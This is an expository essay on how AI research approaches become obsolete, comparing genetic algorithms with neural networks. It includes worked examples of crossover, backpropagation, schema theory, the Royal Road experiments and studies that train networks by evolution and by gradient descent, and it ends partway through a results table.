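# How approaches in AI research become obsolete, and what this does to forecasts: genetic algorithms, neural networks and other cases

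## Genetic algorithms, neural networks and the forecasting problem they illustrate

Several approaches to artificial intelligence, each a family of methods with its own research community, have competed since the 1950s, and the leading approach of one decade was often marginal in the next. In the mid-1990s, genetic algorithms and neural networks both looked promising. A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions using a simplified form of natural selection. A neural network consists of layers of simple units and learns from data by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Neural networks later came to dominate the field, while genetic algorithms became marginal.

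That history is a problem for anyone who forecasts AI by extrapolation. W. Daniel Hillis, a computer scientist who cofounded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, estimated that engineers would need three hundred years to build a thinking machine piece by piece. In *Close To The Singularity* (Hillis, 1996), he suggested evolving one instead. He had already evolved programs that put words in alphabetical order. He started from as many as a hundred million random sequences of instructions, kept the 10 percent that sorted best, exchanged subroutines among them, and repeated the cycle every few milliseconds. By his account, the final program sorted perfectly and outperformed any he could have written by hand, but he could not explain how it worked.

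A forecaster in 1995 who plotted the progress of such programs and extended the line might have been quite accurate about evolved sorting programs, but would have learned almost nothing about when machines would translate or write a page, because those abilities came from neural networks. A forecaster who believed Hillis would have expected thinking machines from the wrong source, and one who later watched genetic algorithms stall might have concluded that machine translation was far off. Asking specialists how far their own subfield has come, as the economist Robin Hanson did in a survey, has the same problem if the approach that will matter is not among the subfields covered.

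### How a genetic algorithm works

John Holland of the University of Michigan invented genetic algorithms in the 1960s. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) reports that Holland's main aim was to study adaptation in nature formally, and that solving particular engineering problems was secondary. To use a genetic algorithm, a programmer first chooses how to encode a candidate solution as a string, usually of ones and zeros. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the example of a robot that has to find an exit within 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a 200-bit string describes a whole route. The string's fitness depends on how near the exit the robot ends up.

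1. Generate a population of random strings.
2. Compute the fitness of each string.
3. Select pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter strings. The same string can become a parent more than once.
4. With some probability, recombine each pair: cut both strings at the same random point and swap the tails. Practitioners call this crossover.
5. Mutate the offspring by flipping each bit with a very small probability.
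6. Replace the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2.

Mitchell's textbook works through one generation with four eight-bit strings, where a string's fitness is the number of ones it contains. A common selection rule divides a string's fitness by the average fitness, here 3, to get the expected number of times it becomes a parent.

| String | Fitness | Expected selections |
|---|---|---|
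| A: 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 2 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the draw pairs B with D, and then B with C. B and D swap everything after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. B and C happen not to cross over, so their offspring are exact copies. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of the first offspring and the first bit of the copy of B. The new population is 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and 01101110, with fitnesses 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, although B, the best string in the old population, has been lost.

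The whole gain came from selection, which gave the four parental places to B, D, B and C, whose average score is 4. Crossover did not change that average, since swapping tails only moves ones from one string to another. The two mutations, both harmful and an unlikely number at Mitchell's rate of one flip per thousand bits, lowered it by half a point. Crossover is useful when parents are good in different places. For example, 11110000 and 00001111 score four each, and crossing them in the middle produces a perfect string and a worthless one. Mutation is needed because none of the four starting strings has a one in the last position, so selection and crossover alone could never produce 11111111. Luger (2025), in *Current AI*, a survey of the field, gives the same reason for including mutation.

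Real applications use longer strings and larger populations, typically 50 to 1,000 bits and 50 to 1,000 candidates, and run for 50 to 500 generations or more. In the basic method, the algorithm receives only a score for each candidate and no information about which bits contributed to it. Holland also offered the schema theorem, a mathematical account of why the method should work. The historian Thomas Haigh is less impressed by the biological analogy. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes the method as essentially a form of hill climbing, an old technique in which a program keeps whatever change improves the score.

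### Neural networks, gradient descent and backpropagation

Each unit in a neural network takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a connection weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Everything the network learns is stored in the weights. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the last layer produces the answer, and the layers between are called "hidden".

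Training a neural network requires examples with known answers and a measure of error, the gap between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) compares this to walking downhill in a hilly landscape with a very large number of dimensions, where each weight is one dimension and height stands for error.

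To take a step, the program needs the slope of the error with respect to every weight, including weights several layers from the output that affect it along many paths. Backpropagation computes those slopes. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, presented backpropagation as a procedure for repeatedly adjusting weights to shrink the difference between actual and desired output.

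The smallest possible case shows the mechanism. Take one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a chain, with an input of 1, a first weight of 2 and a second weight of 3. The hidden unit outputs 2 and the network outputs 6. The right answer is 5, and if error means half the squared difference, the error is 0.5. Now work backwards:

- The error grows at a rate of 6 − 5 = 1 for each unit of output.
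- The output is the second weight times the hidden value of 2, so the slope for the second weight is 1 × 2 = 2.
- The output changes by 3 for each unit of hidden value, so the slope for the hidden value is 1 × 3 = 3.
- The hidden value is the first weight times an input of 1, so the slope for the first weight is 3 × 1 = 3.

Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of each slope from its weight. With a fraction of 0.05, the weights become 1.85 and 2.9, the output falls to 5.365, and the error drops from 0.5 to about 0.07. In a large network, the backward pass reuses each intermediate slope to calculate the slopes further back, so a single pass gives the slope for every weight. Finding the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run of the network for each weight.

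Backpropagation also leads the hidden units to represent features of the task that nobody specified in advance. Rumelhart and colleagues considered this the difference between their method and earlier, simpler ones, such as the training procedure for the perceptron, a neural network of the 1950s.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies belong to the same broad family as Holland's genetic algorithm, but they work on lists of real numbers instead of bit strings. Ingo Rechenberg introduced them in the 1960s to tune the shapes of devices such as airfoils. Mitchell describes Rechenberg's first version as having a population of two, one parent and one mutated offspring. Larger populations and crossover came later.

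In the two-weight network above, the parent is the pair (2, 3), with an error of 0.5. A random perturbation gives (1.8, 3.1), and the network outputs 5.58, with an error of 0.17. This error is lower, so the offspring replaces the parent. If the perturbation had given (2.1, 3.1), the error would have been 1.14 and the parent would have stayed. Later versions try many perturbations at once and move the parent towards the ones that scored best. No version needs a slope from backpropagation, which is an advantage when tuning a physical wing or a program whose output changes abruptly.

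The comparison between genetic algorithms and neural networks is slightly mismatched, because a neural network is a kind of model, while gradient descent and evolution are both ways of finding its weights. Researchers in the 1990s used genetic algorithms to set the weights of neural networks, an application that Mitchell lists among many others. The rivalry was partly over how to train a network and partly over whether a network was the right model to use.

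### The standing of both approaches in the 1990s

Contemporaries often mentioned genetic algorithms and neural networks together. Mitchell (1993), in the *New Scientist* article *Computer Models of Complex Adaptive Systems*, counted both among "the newest and most promising computational methods". Two years later she presented them as examples of the same philosophy. She reported that many researchers had given up on writing the rules of intelligence by hand and now hoped that intelligent behaviour would emerge from simple rules applied on a large scale. The uses she listed for genetic algorithms included circuit layout, factory scheduling, weather prediction and models of the immune system. Holland had already reached a wide public with his 1992 *Scientific American* article *Genetic Algorithms*, which said that living organisms solve problems far better than the best computer programs and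 that programmers could borrow the mechanism of evolution.

Holland and Mitchell both worked on genetic algorithms, so their optimism is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought. But Haigh, writing with hindsight and with no stake in the method, also calls genetic algorithms a hot area of the period. He reports that the philosopher Andy Clark, in a 1996 AI textbook, named three main approaches: symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules; connectionism, then the usual name for work on neural networks; and artificial life. Genetic algorithms were only part of the third category, which also included robots that behave intelligently by reacting directly to their surroundings. Still, Clark's scheme shows that a well-informed observer could place genetic algorithms among the field's leading methods.

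Neural networks had no obvious lead. In 1994 the head of the AI group at Manchester University told Haigh, then a student, that the field was mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three areas of success, of which neural networks were the latest. Two of the group's seven members worked on them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard one, gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters. From 1996, machines for reading bank cheques used a neural network from Bell Labs to recognise digits. But this is a narrow task, and genetic algorithms also had industrial uses. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the outcome from these facts.

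By the end of the decade, enthusiasm for genetic algorithms had faded. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, written for a volume in Holland's honour, concluded that they had "ended up playing only a modest role as design tools" in science and engineering. Luger still counts genetic and emergent methods among the four main themes of AI research, though he dates the development of genetic algorithms and genetic programming from the 1960s to the late 1990s.

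### Overtaken, dead end, dormant, absorbed, fad

People who say that an approach "failed" may mean any of several things, and a forecaster needs to keep them apart.

An *overtaken* approach is one that a rival now beats on the tasks people used it for, whatever happens to it later. For example, according to Haigh, mainstream researchers had by about 1992 replaced hand-written grammar rules for analysing sentences with statistical methods that learned from large collections of text.

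A *dead end* is an approach that would not reach the goal in question however much effort went into it. The single-layer perceptron is the clearest case, because its limit has been proved. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how narrow a range of patterns it could recognise. The textbook example is a unit that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *b* ≤ 0. It must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ + *b* > 0 and *w*₂ + *b* > 0. Adding these last two inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b* ≥ 0, so the unit also fires, wrongly, when both inputs are on, however much data or computing power is used to train it.

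A *dormant* approach stalled for want of computing power, data or a missing technique, and later advanced again. Neural networks as a whole fit this description. Adding layers overcame the perceptron's limits, but researchers had no way to train those layers until backpropagation. Even then, they needed far more data and computing power than they had. Haigh found no discussion of neural networks in the AI textbooks of the 1980s and considers the approach marginal until the 2010s. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet easily won a major image-recognition contest against specialised programs refined over years. The verdict "dead end" was correct for single-layer networks but not for neural networks as a whole, so such a verdict depends heavily on how broadly the approach is defined.

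An *absorbed* approach survives as a component of systems built on another approach. Luger gives the example of semantic networks, a symbolic method from the 1960s for storing knowledge as linked concepts. Their scheme of inheritance between general and specific concepts became a standard part of ordinary programming languages. Evolutionary search may be going the same way. The blog A History of AI cites AlphaEvolve, released by Google DeepMind in May 2025, in which a language model proposes the mutations.

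A *fad* is a rise in attention that an approach's tested performance does not support. Artificial life may be an example. Interest in it grew rapidly in the early 1990s, and Haigh says that it later fizzled as an overarching discipline. He records the attention but no test of performance, so the label is provisional. Some people suspected that genetic algorithms were at least partly a fad too. *Evolutionary computation*, an online notebook whose writer greatly admired Holland's book, remarks that nobody would have made a fuss if Holland had picked a dull name such as "stochastic combinatory optimization". This complaint is about publicity, and the method could still have been sound.

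For forecasts, the most important distinction is between an approach that has been overtaken and one that is a dead end. An approach has been overtaken when a rival works better with the computers and data of the time. Calling it a dead end is a claim about all future effort, and requires a proof like the one above or a long record of effort without progress. Once an approach is overtaken, evidence about whether it is a dead end tends to stop accumulating, because students and grants follow the rival and hardly anyone finds out what the older method would have done with a thousand times the computing power. Toffoli's verdict of 2000 is good evidence that genetic algorithms had disappointed as design tools by then, but much weaker evidence about what they could do on later machines or in combination with methods that did not yet exist.

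A forecaster who wants to use the history of AI therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether the approaches that rivals overtook ended, went unused for a time or survived as part of something else. The second is whether anyone could have recognised the fads at the time, without waiting to see which approaches succeeded. The third is whether a list of subfields as researchers defined them decades ago is still a fair measure of AI's progress if the field keeps changing its methods.

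## What theory said about evolutionary search and gradient descent

A proof can show that an approach is a dead end, as Minsky and Papert's did for the single-layer perceptron. In the mid-1990s nobody had such a proof against genetic algorithms. Their best-known theorem, Holland's schema theorem, seemed to explain why they should work well, but critics were already arguing that it explained much less than its users thought. A simple calculation of how much computation it takes to find a slope also favoured gradient descent for training large neural networks.

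### The schema theorem

Holland's theorem is about patterns that strings share. A *schema* is a template of ones, zeros and asterisks, where an asterisk matches either digit. The schema `111*****` covers every eight-bit string that begins with three ones. Its *order* is the number of positions it fixes, here 3. Its *defining length* is the distance from the first fixed position to the last, here 2, which is also the number of places where a crossover cut would separate the fixed digits.

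White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives the theorem for an algorithm that selects parents in proportion to fitness and cuts them at a single point. In slightly simplified notation:

expected *m*′ ≥ *m* × (*f* / *f̄*) × (1 − *c* × *d* / (*L* − 1)) × (1 − *q*)ᵏ

*m* is the number of strings in the population that match the schema, and *m*′ is the number that match it in the next generation. The average fitness is *f* for the matching strings and *f̄* for the whole population. *L* is the length of the strings, *d* is the schema's defining length, *k* is its order, *c* is the probability of crossover and *q* is the probability that mutation flips a given bit. The fraction *f* / *f̄* is the effect of selection, and the last two brackets account for losses from crossover and mutation.

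Mitchell's four strings provide a numerical case. String B, 11101110, has a fitness of 6 in a population that averages 3. Suppose that *c* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.001. B is the only string that matches either of these two schemas:

| Schema | Order | Defining length | *f* / *f̄* | Share that survives crossover | Lower bound on expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `111*****` | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
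| `1*****1*` | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Selection favours both schemas equally, but the theorem guarantees growth only for the short one. If `111*****` kept multiplying by 1.6 each generation, one copy would become about 110 in ten generations, but growth slows because the population's average fitness rises as the schema spreads. The theorem also concerns expected numbers, so a single run can go differently. In the generation worked through earlier, `111*****` disappeared because crossover broke it in one pair and mutation broke it in the other.

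The formula is an inequality because Holland assumed that every cut inside the defining length destroys the schema, and he left out the cases where crossover creates a new copy. He also noticed that each string matches many schemas at once, 256 for a string of eight bits, so scoring one string gives a little information about all of them. He called this implicit parallelism, and it was a large part of the method's appeal.

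### The building-block hypothesis

Holland and his students later explained the success of genetic algorithms with the *building-block hypothesis*. A building block is a short, low-order schema with above-average fitness. According to the hypothesis, a genetic algorithm finds building blocks in different strings and uses crossover to combine them into larger, better ones, as in the earlier example of 11110000 and 00001111.

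The schema theorem shows that good short schemas tend to multiply, but it does not describe how they combine, and its formula counts crossover only as a source of loss. Holland himself wrote with Mitchell and Forrest, in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (1992), that there was no firm theoretical basis for the "folk theorem" that genetic algorithms would beat hill climbing on a wide range of difficult problems, though the belief was common.

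A more damaging criticism came from the population geneticist's side of the subject. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, argued that the schema theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm is performing. He derived it as a special case of an equation that George Price had published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Price's equation gives the average of any measurable property in the next generation:

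next average = average without selection + covariance between parents' relative fitness and the property in their offspring

The same four strings illustrate this, without crossover or mutation. Let the property be 1 for a string that begins with 111 and 0 for any other. Only B begins with 111, so the property's average is 1/4. B's fitness is twice the population average, so the covariance is 2/4 − 1/4 = 1/4. The average in the next generation is then 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, or two strings out of four, which matches the two copies that the schema theorem gives before losses are subtracted.

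The same equation also applies to other properties, such as "fitness above some high threshold". It then describes how often the algorithm produces very good strings, which is what a user wants to know. Altenberg showed that the two covariances are independent, so a schema can spread through the population while the search makes no progress.

His example is a problem in which one string, the needle, has high fitness and all the others have the same low fitness. Suppose the population already contains the needle. Every schema that the needle matches now has above-average fitness, so the short ones spread, as the theorem predicts. But almost all new strings that match those schemas have low fitness, and they are no more likely to score well than strings drawn at random. A genetic algorithm can beat random search only if fitter parents are more likely to have exceptionally fit offspring. That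 depends on how the programmer encoded the problem and on how crossover and mutation act on that encoding.

Burjorjee (2008), in *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis*, wrote that the hypothesis assumes a problem has many short schemas that are better than average, and that combining a few of them often gives something better and rarely something worse. He considered these assumptions far too strong for encodings that programmers choose ad hoc for problems they understand poorly. David Goldberg, a leading defender of the hypothesis, had already dismissed demands for proof, arguing that no formal proof of flight exists either, yet nobody concludes that aeroplanes are unsafe. That is a fair reply when a genetic algorithm already works, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know about problems that nobody has tried yet.

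White is more sympathetic. He accepts that experiments count against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the algorithm always converges on the patterns with the best average fitness, but he thinks the usual version is vague enough to be true on some reading. He also credits Riccardo Poli with answering the main objections to schema theory, partly by replacing the inequality with exact equations that include the copies of a pattern that crossover creates. Poli's first paper on the subject appeared in 1997, so a forecaster in 1995 could not have used it.

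### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell and colleagues tested the hypothesis on problems designed to suit it. In the simplest, R1, a string of 64 bits is divided into eight blocks of eight. Each block that consists entirely of ones adds 8 points, and an incomplete block adds nothing. The blocks are short and never conflict, and crossover can combine them directly. The team expected this structure to provide a "royal road" to the solution. They expected hill climbing to do badly, because a climber that changes one bit at a time can't raise its score until it completes a block.

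In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest reported how many strings each method had to score before it found the best one, averaged over 200 runs. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations. Two traditional hill climbers, which accept a change only if it raises the score, never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. A third method, random-mutation hill climbing, flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the result if the score is equal or higher. It needed 6,179 evaluations.

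The climber that accepts equal scores did better because it can wander across flat stretches, where the other two give up and start again, as Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes*. Its speed is easy to predict. Completing one particular block takes about 301 flips on average. With eight blocks, the first takes about that long, but later ones take longer because more flips are wasted on finished blocks. The predicted total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about 6,549, close to the observed figure.

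The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of what the team called hitchhiking. When a string completes its first block, it scores far above its rivals and its copies soon fill the population. The zeros elsewhere in the string spread along with the completed block. Most strings then have the same unfinished blocks, and crossover between them produces nothing new. Hitchhiking therefore removes the variety that implicit parallelism depends on.

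To find out how much was being lost, the team analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that is given the right blocks in advance and saves each one as soon as it appears in a random string. Their formula gives about 700 evaluations for R1, roughly a ninth of the hill climber's figure and just over a hundredth of the real algorithm's. Nobody could use this method, since it must be given the answer, but it shows that recombination could in principle be very fast.

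They then designed a problem, R4, that reduced hitchhiking. It used strings of 128 bits and smaller rewards for progress, so that one lucky string could not take over the population so quickly. The genetic algorithm reached the intermediate levels much faster than the hill climber, and reached the third of the four levels about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations, and the team called the results preliminary.

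Later work left the matter open. In 1995 Juels and Wattenberg compared simple hill climbing with published genetic algorithms on two problems chosen by other researchers, one in logic and one in factory scheduling, and hill climbing did as well or better. But Prügel-Bennett (2004), in *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing*, constructed a problem with a series of hurdles on which a genetic algorithm with crossover clearly beat every hill climber he tried. The reason for the original failure also remained in dispute, and Howard and Sheppard (2004) noted in *The Royal Road Not Taken* that researchers had offered several different explanations.

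The result on R1 matters because supporters of the building-block hypothesis, including the inventor of genetic algorithms, built the problem expecting a genetic algorithm to win easily, and they were wrong. R1 is an artificial problem, however, and the result does not show that genetic algorithms are useless.

### No free lunch, and a missing book

David Wolpert and William Macready circulated their no-free-lunch theorems in 1995 and published them in 1997. The theorems cover search methods that learn about a problem only by scoring candidates and never score the same candidate twice. All such methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

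A small example with three candidates, each scoring either 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible problems, one for each way of assigning the scores. Whichever candidate a method tries first will score 1 in four of them. Among the other four, the second candidate scores 1 in two, and among the remaining two, the third scores 1 in one. No search order or rule for choosing the next candidate can improve on this, because across the eight problems the scores already seen give no information about the rest.

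So no search method is best for all problems, and a general claim that evolution is a superior way to search can be right only with some assumption about the problems. The choice of method still matters, because almost all the problems in Wolpert and Macready's average are patternless, with no connection between the scores of similar candidates, and real problems are seldom like that. A slightly altered wing usually flies about as well as the original, and a method that exploits this will beat one that does not. Altenberg reached a similar conclusion by another route, tracing the power of genetic algorithms to knowledge of the fitness function built into their operators. The theorems also do not cover gradient descent as neural networks use it, since backpropagation supplies slopes as well as scores.

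Evolutionary search lacked an account of which problems it suits. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, complained about this in a panel statement in *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence* (Selman, Brooks and colleagues, 1996). He called recent results from evolutionary systems "tantalizing" and "spectacular", citing the work of Karl Sims, but found it hard to see how to carry a success over to a new problem. He said that the field had no equivalent of Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, and he wanted mathematics that would set out the strengths and weaknesses of the approach. Brooks was referring to systems more elaborate than a plain genetic algorithm, with genetic strings of variable length and a stage of growth between the string and the finished design. His complaint still applies to forecasting, because nobody had a theory from which to work out what would follow Sims's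 successes.

### The cost of a gradient

Researchers also had no general theory of what neural networks would become able to do. But the networks had an efficient way to learn from errors, and its advantage over random perturbation can be shown by arithmetic.

Running a network forwards takes one multiplication for each weight. Backpropagation takes about two more per weight, one to find the slope for that weight and one to pass the slope back to the unit before it. Finding the slopes for all *n* weights therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes in total, however large *n* is.

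An evolution strategy has to estimate the same slopes from scores alone. Let *g* be the true gradient, the vector of all *n* slopes, and let |*g*| be its magnitude.

1. Draw a list *ε* of *n* independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Shift the weights by a small multiple of *ε*, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compare the two errors. This costs two forward passes and gives the slope along *ε*.
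2. Multiply *ε* by that slope. The result is an estimate of the whole gradient, and it is correct on average.
3. Work out how noisy the estimate is. If the first axis points along *g*, the slope along *ε* is |*g*|*ε*₁, and the squared length of the estimate is |*g*|² × *ε*₁² × (*ε*₁² + … + *ε*ₙ²). The mean of *ε*₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other *n* − 1 products has a mean of 1, so the expected squared length is (*n* + 2)|*g*|². Subtracting |*g*|² for the true gradient leaves an expected squared error of (*n* + 1)|*g*|².
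4. Average *N* such estimates, which divides the squared error by *N*.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove a more general version of this result that also covers a cheaper kind of perturbation. The averaged estimate has an expected squared length of |*g*|² × (1 + (*n* + 1)/*N*), of which only |*g*|² comes from the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is therefore roughly √(*N* / (*N* + *n* + 1)). For a network with a million weights:

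| Method | Forward passes or equivalent | Approximate cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 perturbations | 200 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 perturbations | 20,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 perturbations | 2,000,000 | 0.71 |
| Backpropagation | about 3 | 1 |

With 100 perturbations, the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. If the error surface curves equally in every direction, the best step along the estimate reduces the error by the square of the cosine of the angle between them times what a true gradient step would achieve, here a ten-thousandth. The evolution strategy would need some 10,000 steps, or two million forward passes, to match one backpropagation step, which takes as much computation as three forward passes. Using more perturbations per step hardly changes the ratio, because progress and computation rise together until *N* approaches *n*. On these assumptions,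 the evolution strategy needs about two-thirds of *n* times as much computation as backpropagation, so its disadvantage grows with the network. Kaya and Hashemi describe a variant that needs only one forward pass per perturbation, which would halve the disadvantage.

This calculation applies only where the error changes smoothly enough for backpropagation to work. It also leaves out crossover, so it does not apply directly to Holland's genetic algorithm. Testing perturbations on many machines at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work.

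### Whether all the directions matter

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that all *n* directions matter equally. Suppose the error surface is nearly flat in all but *s* of them. Most of the noise in the estimate then falls in the flat directions, where it does little harm. Within the *s* directions that matter, the cosine is about √(*N* / (*N* + *s* + 1)). With 100 perturbations and *s* equal to 100, this is 0.71, although the cosine with the full gradient of the million-weight network is still 0.01. The number of directions that matter is often called the effective dimension. If it is small, the number of perturbations evolution needs depends much less on the size of the network.

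The best evidence for this is indirect. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned language models with billions of weights using only 30 perturbations at a time, where earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. For a model with seven billion weights, the formula gives a cosine of less than 0.0001, so a forecaster who relied on *n* alone would have expected no useful progress. A small effective dimension would explain the result, but Qiu and colleagues did not measure it. They also started from trained models, which may have far fewer directions left that matter than a network with random weights. The argument is therefore plausible for adjusting a trained model but largely unsupported for training one from scratch.

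### What a forecaster could have known in 1995

Most of this was already known at the time. Backpropagation was nine years old, the noise calculation needs only elementary probability, and the first Royal Road results and Altenberg's criticism had been published. A forecaster could have concluded that gradient descent would beat evolution at training networks with many weights and a smooth measure of error. Even with 10,000 weights, evolution is at a disadvantage of several thousand to one by the simple calculation.

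Forecasters could not tell from the amount of computation a gradient required whether such networks would lead to artificial intelligence. A large network might never have learned to translate or write, and gradient descent might have got stuck in poor solutions, which was a common worry at the time. A forecaster who expected progress to come from robot bodies, or from programs whose behaviour changed abruptly, would have had little use for gradients.

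The theory of genetic algorithms justified doubt about the optimists' reasons, but it didn't show that the method was a dead end. Hillis's sorting programs worked, yet neither the schema theorem nor the building-block hypothesis gave any reason to expect the same method to produce a thinking machine. The most useful check was probably an easy one that Juels and Wattenberg carried out, which was to run a simple hill climber on the same problem and see whether the genetic algorithm did any better.

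## Experiments that trained neural networks by evolution and by gradient descent

The simple calculation above implies that gradient descent should beat evolution wherever the error changes smoothly with the weights, and by a wider margin in larger networks. Researchers have tested this since the late 1980s by training the same network with both methods. Their early results conflicted, and the later ones depended heavily on the kind of task and on how good the gradient-based method was.

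### Small networks, 1989 to 1998

Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, reported that evolution outperformed gradient descent. The engineering company BBN was building a system to detect interesting signals in ocean noise, and it had about 1,200 fragments of sonar images that an expert had labelled. The network received four measurements of a fragment and had to decide whether the signal was interesting, as about 30 percent were. Its hidden layers had seven and ten units, giving it 108 connection weights and 18 thresholds, or 126 numbers to learn. The training set contained 236 examples.

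The genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 candidates, each a list of 126 real numbers, and scored them by their squared error on the training set. Montana and Davis tried several kinds of mutation and crossover and averaged ten runs of each. The best mutation changed all the incoming weights of two units at once, while three kinds of crossover performed about equally well. They then compared the tuned algorithm with standard backpropagation and reported that it did better. They blamed backpropagation's worse result on gradient descent getting stuck in local minima, which are solutions better than all their close neighbours but much worse than the best one. They expected this problem to grow with the complexity of the task for gradient descent, but not for genetic algorithms.

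Montana and Davis's backpropagation baseline was probably weak, though nobody can be sure. Kitano (1990), in *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training*, complained that they had not said which version of backpropagation they used or with what settings, and that other researchers had no access to the sonar data. A faster variant called quickprop had been available since 1988. Montana and Davis tuned their genetic algorithm over several rounds, and there is no sign that they did comparable work on backpropagation.

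Kitano, then at Carnegie Mellon University, used public problems that anyone could repeat. In an encoder problem, exactly one of the network's inputs is on, and the network has to reproduce the pattern at its outputs after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. A 16-4-16 encoder has 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 16 outputs. Kitano counted one evaluation by the genetic algorithm as half a training pass, because it involves no backward computation. His figures for reducing the error to a tenth of its maximum, counted this way, are as follows.

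| Encoder | Numbers to learn | Genetic algorithm, passes | Quickprop, passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2 | 14 | 67 | 8.8 | 8 |
| 3-2-3 | 20 | 1,475 | 9.2 | 160 |
| 4-2-4 | 26 | 1,900 | 9.6 | 198 |
| 8-3-8 | 67 | 1,400 | 9.7 | 144 |
| 10-5-10 | 125 | 575 | 2.4 | 240 |
| 16-4-16 | 164 | 975 | 7.2 | 135 |

Quickprop does far better than the genetic algorithm on every network except the smallest, although the ratio does not grow steadily after that. But a tenth of the maximum error is a loose target, and the genetic algorithm stalled at higher errors on larger networks. Quickprop also did better on the two-spirals problem, where a network with 138 weights has to classify points by which of two intertwined spirals they belong to. Researchers considered that problem hard for backpropagation, so it was a fair test of whether evolution had an advantage.

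Kitano found that gradient methods get stuck. On the task of firing when exactly one of two inputs is on, which a single-layer perceptron cannot learn, between 29 and 45 percent of quickprop runs failed, depending on how he measured the error, and he had to restart them. He included the failed runs when he measured quickprop's speed. He also tried a hybrid in which a genetic algorithm finds a rough solution and backpropagation refines it. The best hybrid was faster than any pure gradient method on that tiny task but slower than quickprop on the 4-2-4 encoder. He concluded that genetic search was at best as efficient as the faster versions of backpropagation in very small networks, and far less efficient in larger ones.

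*Toward global optimization of neural networks* (Sexton, Dorsey and Johnson, 1998) compared the two methods on seven test functions and again recommended the genetic algorithm. But Kitano's study is better evidence than Montana and Davis's, because he named his baseline, chose a strong one and published enough for others to check his work. A forecaster who read both studies in 1990 had good reason to doubt that genetic algorithms would overcome the scaling problem.

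### Video games and a simulated walker, 2017

All these tasks had known right answers, so backpropagation could compute the exact slope of the error. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, and the training method has to determine which actions helped. Backpropagation can compute how the network's weights affect an action, but it can't be applied to a video game itself to compute how the action affects the score. Gradient methods therefore have to estimate that effect by trying actions at random, and they lose much of their advantage over evolution.

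In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks with an evolution strategy that tried about 10,000 perturbations per step. They found it competitive with two leading gradient methods on Atari video games and simulated robots. These were DQN, which predicts the future score from each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, and A3C, which makes actions more likely if they led to good scores. The evolution strategy also finished much sooner when many processors were available. Machines with the same random-number generator produce the same perturbation from the same starting number, or seed, so they only need to exchange seeds and scores, whereas a gradient method would have to send millions of slopes.

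An evolution strategy still estimates a gradient, as the earlier derivation showed. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, asked whether a genetic algorithm that estimates no gradient at all could do the same job. Their network was the one that DQN used, with over four million weights, and it chose actions directly from the pixels on the screen. The algorithm was very simple:

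1. Create 1,000 networks with random weights and let each play one game.
2. Keep the 20 with the highest scores as parents.
3. Make each new network by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding a small random number to every weight.
4. Carry over the best network unchanged. To reduce the influence of luck, choose it by having the top ten play 30 more games each.
5. Repeat from the scoring step.

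Such and colleagues left out crossover for simplicity. They tested the algorithm on 13 games: five on which the evolution strategy had done well, four on which it had done badly, and four more chosen in alphabetical order. The methods did not have equal budgets.

| Method | Game frames | Computation (genetic algorithm = 1) | Running time | Games with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 5 | 7 to 10 days | 3 |
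| A3C | 1 billion | 4 | about 4 days | 4 |
| Evolution strategy | 1 billion | 1 | about 1 hour | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1 billion | 1 | about 1 or 4 hours | 3 |

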